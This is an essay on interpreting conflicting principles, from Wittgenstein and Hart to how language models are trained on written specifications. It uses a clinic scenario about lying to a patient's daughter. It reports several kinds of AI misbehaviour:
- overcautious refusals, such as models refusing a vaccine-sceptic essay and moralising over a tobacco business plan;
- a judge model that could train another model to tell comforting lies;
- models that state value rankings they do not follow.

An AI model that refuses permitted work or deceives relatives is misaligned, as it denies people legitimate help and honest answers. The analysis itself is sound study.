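People acquire this grasp through examples, practice and correction. Someone who has run out of reasons for writing 1,002 can only say, in Wittgenstein's words, "This is simply what I do." Wittgenstein also held that following a rule is a practice, and that thinking one is following it is not enough, because the pupil also thinks he is following it.

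Philosophers dispute how much this establishes. In a 1982 book, Saul Kripke read Wittgenstein as a kind of sceptic who held that no fact about the pupil alone determines which rule he is following, and that only a community's agreement makes it useful to talk about following rules. Many others think Wittgenstein was showing that the sceptical problem rests on the mistaken idea that understanding always involves choosing between interpretations. On either reading, the regress ends in what people have learned to do together.

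The assistant relies on this kind of understanding when it sees that "he is well" would be a lie, and it doesn't need a theory of lying to do so. The two nurses learned the word "lie" in the same way and would correct a child who misused it in the same way, but they have no shared training that tells them whether a lie or a broken promise is worse in this case. Wittgenstein's argument explains how principles can guide people, and so how two principles can clearly apply and clearly conflict, but it doesn't supply a shared practice for resolving the conflict where people lack one.

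### The rule of recognition

Hart used a similar idea to explain where legal authority ends. Adams, in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, traces part of Hart's approach to Wittgenstein, from whom Hart took the view that philosophers make progress by finding out what has puzzled people about a question rather than by building another theory.

Hart's answer to the old question of what makes a law valid starts with a chain of rules. An English county council's by-law is valid because a minister's order allowed the council to make it. The order is valid because a statute gave the minister that power. The statute is valid because Parliament enacted it. No higher legal rule makes Parliament's enactments law. Judges and other officials treat them as law, and criticise any official who does not.

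Hart called the standard at the end of the chain the *rule of recognition*, a second-order norm that identifies which other norms belong to the system. It is neither valid nor invalid, because it is the test of validity. Hart compared it with the metre bar in Paris, which people used to check other measures. The rule exists only because officials accept and use it.

People who accept a rule don't just follow it but also regard breaking it as a mistake. Most people in a town may go to the cinema on Saturdays, but nobody thinks a neighbour who stays at home has done wrong. Where there is a rule that men take off their hats in church, people think a man who keeps his on has made a mistake. Hart thought a rule exists in a group only if at least some of its members treat it as a standard in this way.

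The clinic has a small rule of recognition if its staff treat the ethics committee's signed rulings as settling what they must do. This rule would help the nurses by settling whose reading counts, but they would still have to work out what a ruling means. If the committee wrote "be truthful where appropriate", they would still have to decide when to be truthful. Hart accepted that even a rule of recognition can be uncertain in borderline cases.

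### A final decision can be wrong

The committee can have the last word without the handbook meaning whatever the committee says it means. Hart argued for this distinction with an example from games. Players can keep score themselves by applying a scoring rule, such as "one point each time the ball crosses the line". If they often argue, they may appoint a scorer and agree that the scorer's rulings are *final*. The scorer is still supposed to apply the same rule, so a player can sensibly complain that a ruling was mistaken, though the score will stand.

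Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. The scorer is infallible, because there is no standard that a ruling could fail to meet. Players can predict rulings, but it makes no sense for them to call one wrong.

*Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes that Hart thought judges have some discretion, but less than the scorer has in a game of "scorer's discretion". At the core of a rule, a court can be plainly wrong, even when no one can reverse its decision. It has a choice only at the edges. Hart added that a game can survive some bad rulings, but if the scorer ignores the rule often enough and everyone goes along, the players are no longer playing the same game.

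Hobbes had also allowed that a binding decision can be mistaken. Hart's distinction helps to show what kind of mistake the day nurse could allege. If the committee ruled that "he is well" is an honest answer because it is kindly meant, it would be wrong about a core case, however final its ruling. If it ruled that confidences outweigh honesty in this family's case, she could still argue that it had chosen badly, but only on moral grounds, because the handbook doesn't specify which sentence prevails.

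### Where a machine's interpretation stops

The assistant also has to stop interpreting somewhere, because the daughter is waiting. Where it stops might be determined by a person's decision, a shared practice, or an accident of its training.

A programmer can fix the reading in advance. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, argues that this is one of three unattractive options:

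- With *strict* definitions, the machine gives mechanical answers that most people reject. If "lie" means "state what you believe to be false", the assistant cannot help to hide a surprise party.
- With *flexible* definitions, the machine has to choose among readings that people dispute, and may find loopholes that justify terrible acts.
- If the machine *learns* its readings from human behaviour, it will learn people's failings as well.

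Arvan proposes that machines should imagine how different readings would turn out and negotiate over them with others, as he thinks people do. This reasonably describes how a clinic might improve its handbook over several months, but the assistant cannot negotiate with the daughter about whether it may deceive her.

Language models mostly fall under the third option. Their developers can add written definitions and canons, but the model has to interpret those too, and how it does so depends on its training. He and colleagues found that even under the most helpful method, the five models' average entropy on the most disputed rules stayed between 0.40 and 0.57. Without a method, each model had leanings that differed from rule to rule. Probably no one at the companies concerned decided how their model should read "solely for humanity's benefit", and to that extent the point where interpretation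 stopped was an accident of training.

One could object that the same is true of people. The pupil writes 1,002 because his teachers trained him to, and he did not choose them. Models also learn words from a great deal of text by people who use them correctly, so they share much of the human practice of calling some statements lies. This seems right for core cases, and it is why a model can recognise that "he is well" would be a lie. But agreement alone is a habit in Hart's sense, and it becomes a practice only if somebody treats departures from it as mistakes and corrects them.

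Some training methods leave little room for such correction. In constitutional AI, the method behind Anthropic's 2023 principles, one model judges which of two responses better follows a principle, and a second model learns to produce the kind of response the judge prefers. For the second model, this is very close to scorer's discretion, because it earns reward for whatever the judge approves. If the judge took "be honest" to permit comforting lies to relatives, the second model would learn to tell them, and nothing in the training signal would show that this was a mistake.

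People can turn such a judge back into a fallible scorer by checking a sample of its verdicts against the principle and retraining it when it goes wrong. The clinic's committee could do this if it read some of the assistant's recorded reasons each week and had the power to overrule them. It could check whether the assistant had understood the word "lie" correctly, because everyone at the clinic already knows how to use the word. But the committee would be in the same position as the two nurses when deciding whether a lie is worse than a broken promise. It could give the assistant a final answer, but until the clinic has a shared practice on that question, it could not show from the handbook's wording that the assistant's previous answer was a mistake.

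## How language models apply written principles that conflict

A company that trains a language model is in much the same position as the clinic's committee, but with far more cases. It writes down principles, and people or programs then interpret them in thousands of comparisons between possible responses before the model answers any users.

### From a document to a model

A model specification affects what a model does mostly through training. A common method has five steps:

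1. The developer writes principles, such as "be honest" and "respect privacy".
2. A model produces two replies to the same request.
3. An annotator, who may be a person or another model, picks the better reply.
4. A *reward model* learns from many such choices to give any reply a score.
5. The language model learns to produce replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

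The annotator at step 3 therefore interprets the principles, and companies have chosen annotators in different ways. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who largely let annotators use their own intuitions about what "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" mean. They also report that OpenAI once selected annotators partly by how much they agreed with its researchers.

Training can turn a divided verdict into a nearly uniform one. Researchers usually assume at step 4 that if two replies have scores r₁ and r₀, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is

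P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀))

Suppose 70 out of 100 annotators would tell the daughter the truth. The two scores then differ by about 0.85. At step 5 the developer chooses λ, the size of the penalty for changing the original model. In theory, training multiplies the original odds of the truthful reply by e^((r₁ − r₀)/λ). If the original model was equally likely to give either reply and λ is 1, the trained model tells the truth 70% of the time, matching the share of annotators who would. If λ is 0.2, it tells the truth about 99% of the time. The 30 annotators who would have kept the promise then have almost no influence on what the model tells families, though the developer may have chosen λ for purely technical reasons.

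In constitutional AI, described earlier, the annotator is a model. According to an older Anthropic statement quoted by Buyl and colleagues, the model "pulls one of these principles each time" it criticises a reply or compares two. It uses only one principle at a time, so it never faces a conflict between them. It favours the truth when it draws a principle about honesty and the lie when it draws one about confidentiality. If the list contains three principles about honesty and one about confidentiality, the model favours the truth in about three-quarters of the draws that bear on the daughter's question. The number of times a theme appears in the list therefore acts as a weight, whether or not anyone intended it.

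A developer can also train a model to consult the text itself. In OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a model learns to reason through written safety specifications before it answers. The model then interprets the specifications when the daughter asks, but it still does so in the way it was trained to.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's Model Spec contains a strict priority order, but the order mainly ranks the sources of instructions. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction one of five levels of authority:

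- *Root:* fixed rules from OpenAI that nobody can override in a conversation. Most are prohibitions, for example on helping to cause catastrophes or direct physical harm.
- *System:* rules that OpenAI can vary between products or groups of users.
- *Developer:* instructions from a customer who builds an application on the model, such as the clinic.
- *User:* instructions from the person using the application.
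- *Guideline:* defaults, such as the one against swearing, that the context can override. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has overridden that one without mentioning it.

A higher level prevails over a lower one. Within a level, a later message prevails over an earlier one that it contradicts, as in the legal maxim that a later law overrides an earlier one. If two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction.

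Each principle in the document also has a level. Truthfulness is a user-level default, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only explicit instructions can override such defaults. OpenAI does not want a model's standard of truth to change with the mood of a conversation.

OpenAI revised the document again in December 2025 and August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the first update added principles for users under 18. The second clarified, among other things, how a model should respond to false premises. Neither announcement mentions a change to the five levels.

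Suppose the clinic runs its assistant on an OpenAI model. The father usually talks to it alone, and so does his daughter, so something has to carry his promise into her conversation. The result depends on how it gets there:

| How the promise reaches the daughter's conversation | Its authority | What the priority order favours |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic instructs the assistant to say that the father is well | Developer | The lie |
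| The clinic instructs the assistant to keep patients' confidences | Developer, but with no mention of lying | A refusal |
| The father made his request earlier in a conversation that both of them use | User | The truth, because her request came later |
| The assistant finds a note about the promise in the father's file | None by default | The truth |

The second row is the hardest to settle. The clinic's instruction rules out "yes", and the default of truthfulness rules out "no" because the instruction does not explicitly permit a lie. Refusing to answer follows the wording of both but gives the secret away. OpenAI also tells its models to respect the intent behind a higher-level instruction, and the clinic may well have wanted to keep relatives from finding out. The night nurse could use that rule to argue for the lie, and the day nurse could answer that an implied intention is not an explicit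 instruction.

The last row follows from a sensible precaution against malicious instructions in web pages and files. By default, text that a program retrieves has no authority. OpenAI later clarified that a model may sometimes give such text implicit authority if this fits what the user intends, but the user in this conversation is the daughter. An engineer at the clinic who chooses where the software stores promises may therefore determine whether the assistant keeps them, without considering the ethics of lying.

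All four results assume that no root or system rule applies. Root rules include avoiding illegal acts, so a law on medical confidentiality could forbid disclosure in every row. OpenAI also commits to safeguarding people's privacy in their interactions with AI, which supports the father, but this commitment is about OpenAI's policies in general and does not specify what a model should tell a relative who asks.

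Suppose two root rules did conflict, because the law forbade disclosure while silence put the daughter in physical danger. Defaulting to inaction makes sense when either action might be catastrophic and doing nothing is safe. But here, refusing to answer would itself reveal to the daughter what the law forbids the assistant to disclose.

### What OpenAI leaves to judgement, and who has the final say

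The chain of command settles many conflicts without anybody having to compare the principles. For the rest, OpenAI gives its models lists of considerations to balance, such as whether an action is reversible and in proportion to the task, and short examples of good and bad replies to difficult requests. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the bad reply insists on discussing the ethics of tobacco first. OpenAI compares its general principles to a written constitution and its specific rulings to case law, much as Caputo compares models with judges.

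OpenAI rejects the idea that a sufficiently capable model could work out the right balance from a short list of goals. It writes, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make", and adds that explicit rules give people something they can debate and change. This seems right for the patient's case. The two nurses are both intelligent but disagree, and a more intelligent third nurse would still side with one of them.

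OpenAI has the final say over its Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI has made many changes in response to public comments, but the public cannot vote on the text or appeal to a court. OpenAI is therefore an authoritative interpreter in the sense used earlier, because its reading binds the model even if it isn't the best one.

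OpenAI says it ranks sources because training models to act on their own view of what benefits society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The ranking reduces this problem but does not remove it. OpenAI still decided to place truthfulness at a level where a clinic can override it, and that decision settles the first row of the table. The company's stated goals also include protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. When that goal conflicts with a user's interests, OpenAI judges its own case, which Locke would have objected to.

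### Measuring the annotators' discretion

If annotators interpret the principles, it should be possible to find out how. Buyl and colleagues compare an annotator's choices with what each principle would favour by itself. For a principle *c* and two replies, Pref꜀ is 1 if the first reply follows the principle better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if there is no clear difference. Every pair of replies then falls into one of three classes:

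- *Consensus:* at least one principle favours a reply, and none favours the other.
- *Conflict:* two principles favour different replies, so that Pref꜀ × Pref꜀′ = −1 for some pair.
- *Indifference:* every principle scores 0.

When the choice is between "he is ill" and "he is well", truthfulness scores 1 and the promise scores −1, so the principles conflict. If the assistant instead had to choose between a gentle and a brutal way of saying "he is ill", kindness would favour the gentle one and the other two principles would score 0, so there would be a consensus.

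The researchers call a choice *arbitrary* if an annotator goes against a consensus. The *supremacy* of one principle over another is the share of conflicts between them in which the annotator sides with the first. The researchers use these shares to calculate a priority for each principle, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. The *discrepancy* between two annotators is the share of pairs of principles that they rank in opposite orders. It is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed rankings, and about 50% for unrelated ones.

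Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to two public collections of human choices between replies. One was the part of an Anthropic collection that concerns harmlessness, and the other came from Peking University (PKU). They used 21 starting principles from Anthropic's public consultation, and GPT-4o judged which reply each principle favoured. Between 15% and 20% of the pairs were conflicts. The table shows how annotators handled the pairs, in percentages:

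| Annotator | Arbitrary choices, Anthropic data | Arbitrary choices, PKU data | Discrepancy with humans, Anthropic data | Discrepancy with humans, PKU data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28.9 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Reward model built on Llama 3 | 21.8 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, after training | 67.3 | 50.3 | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| Mistral 7B, after training | 9.1 | 60.1 | 43.9 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
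| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 | 35.1 | 25.1 |

In the Anthropic data, no principle won or lost every time, but the human annotators sided most often with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, as one would expect in data about avoiding harm.

The most important result is that reward models ranked the principles much as the human annotators did, but language models trained on the reward models' scores did not. Llama's discrepancy with the human ranking on the Anthropic data was 69.0% before this training and 71.2% after, a difference well within the margin of error. The training apparently did not teach the language models the annotators' way of settling conflicts.

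That conclusion needs some caution. Buyl and colleagues measured the models' priorities by asking them which of two replies was better. A model might learn to write replies that the annotators would like without learning to judge other replies as they do. The two models trained in this experiment were also small.

The word "arbitrary" is also too strong for what the measure detects. The people who made these choices were not working from the 21 principles. A consensus can consist of one principle that favours a reply and 20 that score 0. If only obedience favours a reply, and an annotator rejects it for a good reason missing from the list, the choice counts as arbitrary. The 28.9% figure therefore measures how far people's choices differ from this list as GPT-4o reads it. GPT-4o's own score is close to zero because, as the researchers point out, they were comparing it with itself.

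Supremacy has a different limitation because it ignores why an annotator chose one principle over another. Suppose one annotator sides with truthfulness over confidentiality whenever a relative's health is at stake, and with confidentiality otherwise, while another decides on a whim. If each sides with truthfulness in 70% of conflicts, they get the same score. Any measure that reduces a person's judgement to one number per principle will make someone who weighs principles case by case, as Ross recommended, look inconsistent.

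Developers cannot easily remove the need for discretion by rewriting the principles. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs of responses that no principle decides between, but it also gives the principles more ways to conflict. Narrowing principles reduces conflict but leaves more pairs that no principle covers. If a clinic deleted "keep patients' confidences" from its handbook, that principle could no longer conflict with honesty, but the handbook would give staff no guidance when a neighbour asked about the father.

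### Testing a specification with hard cases

Zhang and colleagues looked for conflicts that the written principles fail to settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations with users, and had language models write requests in which the paired values conflicted. They also produced versions in which the user strongly preferred one value. In one example, someone about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will "definitely" halve costs.

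Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly favoured). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the higher one as their measure of disagreement. Among more than 300,000 varied scenarios, at least two models differed significantly in over 220,000, and the models as a whole diverged markedly in over 70,000.

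The researchers set the threshold for high disagreement at a standard deviation of 1.5, which a single unusual model can be enough to exceed. If eleven models told the daughter the truth and scored 6 for truthfulness, and one lied and scored 0, the standard deviation would be about 1.7.

They then checked whether five OpenAI models complied with the April 2025 edition of the Model Spec. An answer failed if a majority of the three judge models found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind:

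| Result | Random scenarios | All twelve models disagreed highly | OpenAI's models disagreed highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five passed | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some passed and some failed | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All five failed | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

All five models failed in 11 of the random scenarios and in 51 of those on which OpenAI's models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues infer that disagreement between models points to faults in the specification. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

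1. If a specification is clear and consistent, at least one possible answer complies with it.
2. When five models give very different answers, at least one of them is likely to comply.
3. So if the answers differ widely and all of them fail, the specification probably contains a contradiction or an ambiguity.

The argument is reasonable, and some of the examples support it, such as the conflict described earlier between safety restrictions and assuming the best of users. But it applies only to the bottom row of the table. In 77% of the scenarios on which OpenAI's models disagreed, some answers passed and others failed. Since the judges could tell good answers from bad ones in those scenarios, the simplest explanation is that some of the models had not learned to follow the text.

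OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new edition, can teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and cannot cover every situation. A model can also generalise from its training in ways nobody intended. Any of these could make five models disagree about a clear principle.

In a further 17.9% of those scenarios, the answers differed but all of them passed. When one user wanted to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested safer alternatives. Zhang and colleagues think the specification lacks detail here, since the more helpful refusals seem better. The latitude could also be deliberate, as when a moral theory lets a rescuer choose which swimmer to save.

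Even a failure by all five models can have a cause other than unclear text, because models from the same company may share a flaw. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think the refusal follows the principle of factual accuracy but violates the principle of presenting any point of view. But they also note that, under the Model Spec, models should help with the tobacco company's plan without moralising. If that example covers the vaccine essay, the text was clear enough and the models were too cautious.

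The failure rate also depends on the choice of judges. One judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers, while the other two flagged 35.5% and 36.5%. Because the three agreed only moderately, as reported earlier, the rate depends heavily on how one combines their verdicts. Among the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7% if a majority of judges had to flag each answer, and in 49.4% if one judge was enough. He and colleagues' interpretive constraints might narrow that gap, but until it narrows, the failure rate reflects the judges' reading of the text as much as the text itself.

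Agreement among models can also hide a conflict between principles. If all twelve models told the daughter the truth because they had learned the same habit in training, Zhang and colleagues' method would not flag her question, although "do not lie" and "keep your promises" would still conflict. Checking for disagreement is an easy way to find passages that people should reread, but disagreement does not prove that a passage is faulty. A stronger test would be to rewrite the passage, retrain the models and see whether their answers converge.

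None of these percentages measures how often principles conflict when people use the models. Zhang and colleagues designed every scenario to force a conflict. Buyl and colleagues did not design their pairs this way, but their conflict rate of 15–20% depends on the 21 principles they chose and on data about harmful requests. To learn how often models are asked questions like the daughter's, researchers would have to sample ordinary conversations.

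The results show that where the written principles leave room for interpretation, a model's maker influences which value prevails. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. A family might therefore get a different answer after the clinic switched to another company's model, even if the clinic's handbook stayed the same.

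### Newer models

The models in both studies are now old. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models. OpenAI removed four of them from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled the fifth, o3, for removal in August, though neither decision affected API access. OpenAI has also revised the Model Spec several times since the edition they used. The exact failure rates are therefore weak evidence about current models, but the objections to the inference would apply equally to new tests.

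OpenAI has since begun to publish its own tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents scenarios for measuring how well models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI believes the results reflect real and broad improvement over time, but acknowledges that older models score slightly worse partly because the tests use newer policies. The scenarios cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. This is a good way to check whether a model follows each statement, but it may be less effective at finding conflicts, which appear only when two statements apply to the same request.

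### Stated and revealed priorities

A clinic might try to predict what its assistant would tell the daughter by asking it whether truthfulness or privacy matters more. The answer would be a *stated* priority, which can differ from the *revealed* priority shown by what the assistant does when she asks. *Mind the Gap* compares the two in 24 language models, using 16 values drawn from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published principles, including truthfulness and privacy.

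To find the stated priorities, the researchers asked each model to choose between pairs of values in the abstract. To find the revealed ones, they gave it 3,000 detailed dilemmas, which other researchers had developed from short questions such as whether it would lie to save a sick child. Each method produced a ranking of the 16 values. The researchers compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

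ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of values and *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

The result depended heavily on which answers the researchers allowed. When models had to choose one side in both parts, the correlation varied widely between models. When they could also say "equal" or "it depends" in the abstract part, the correlation rose for most models, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Under this method, more capable models also tended to have a smaller gap. But when models could say "it depends" about the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few definite choices remained.

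"It depends" may be the right answer to the abstract question of whether truthfulness outranks privacy. A person who thinks the daughter's claim is stronger if the illness is hereditary has no fixed ranking to report. If a questionnaire forces her to state one, any resulting gap between her ranking and her choices is due more to the questionnaire than to her. In the dilemmas, the assistant has to tell the daughter something, so a forced choice there is closer to the situation it will actually face.

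Even a very high correlation would not reassure the clinic. Suppose a model ranks truthfulness first and privacy second when asked, but acts as if the order were reversed, and the other 14 values keep their places. Then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.997, but the model's behavior still contradicts its stated ranking in the conflict between truthfulness and privacy, the one that matters to this family.

The clinic could try to close the gap by writing the ranking into the assistant's instructions. The researchers tested this by giving each model its own stated ranking before it faced the dilemmas. A few models then followed their ranking more closely, but many, including all the Claude models, followed it less closely. The paper cites earlier work in which such instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. A short instruction about truthfulness and privacy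 alone might therefore work better than a complete list. To find out, the clinic would have to ask the assistant the daughter's question in many different wordings and read its answers.
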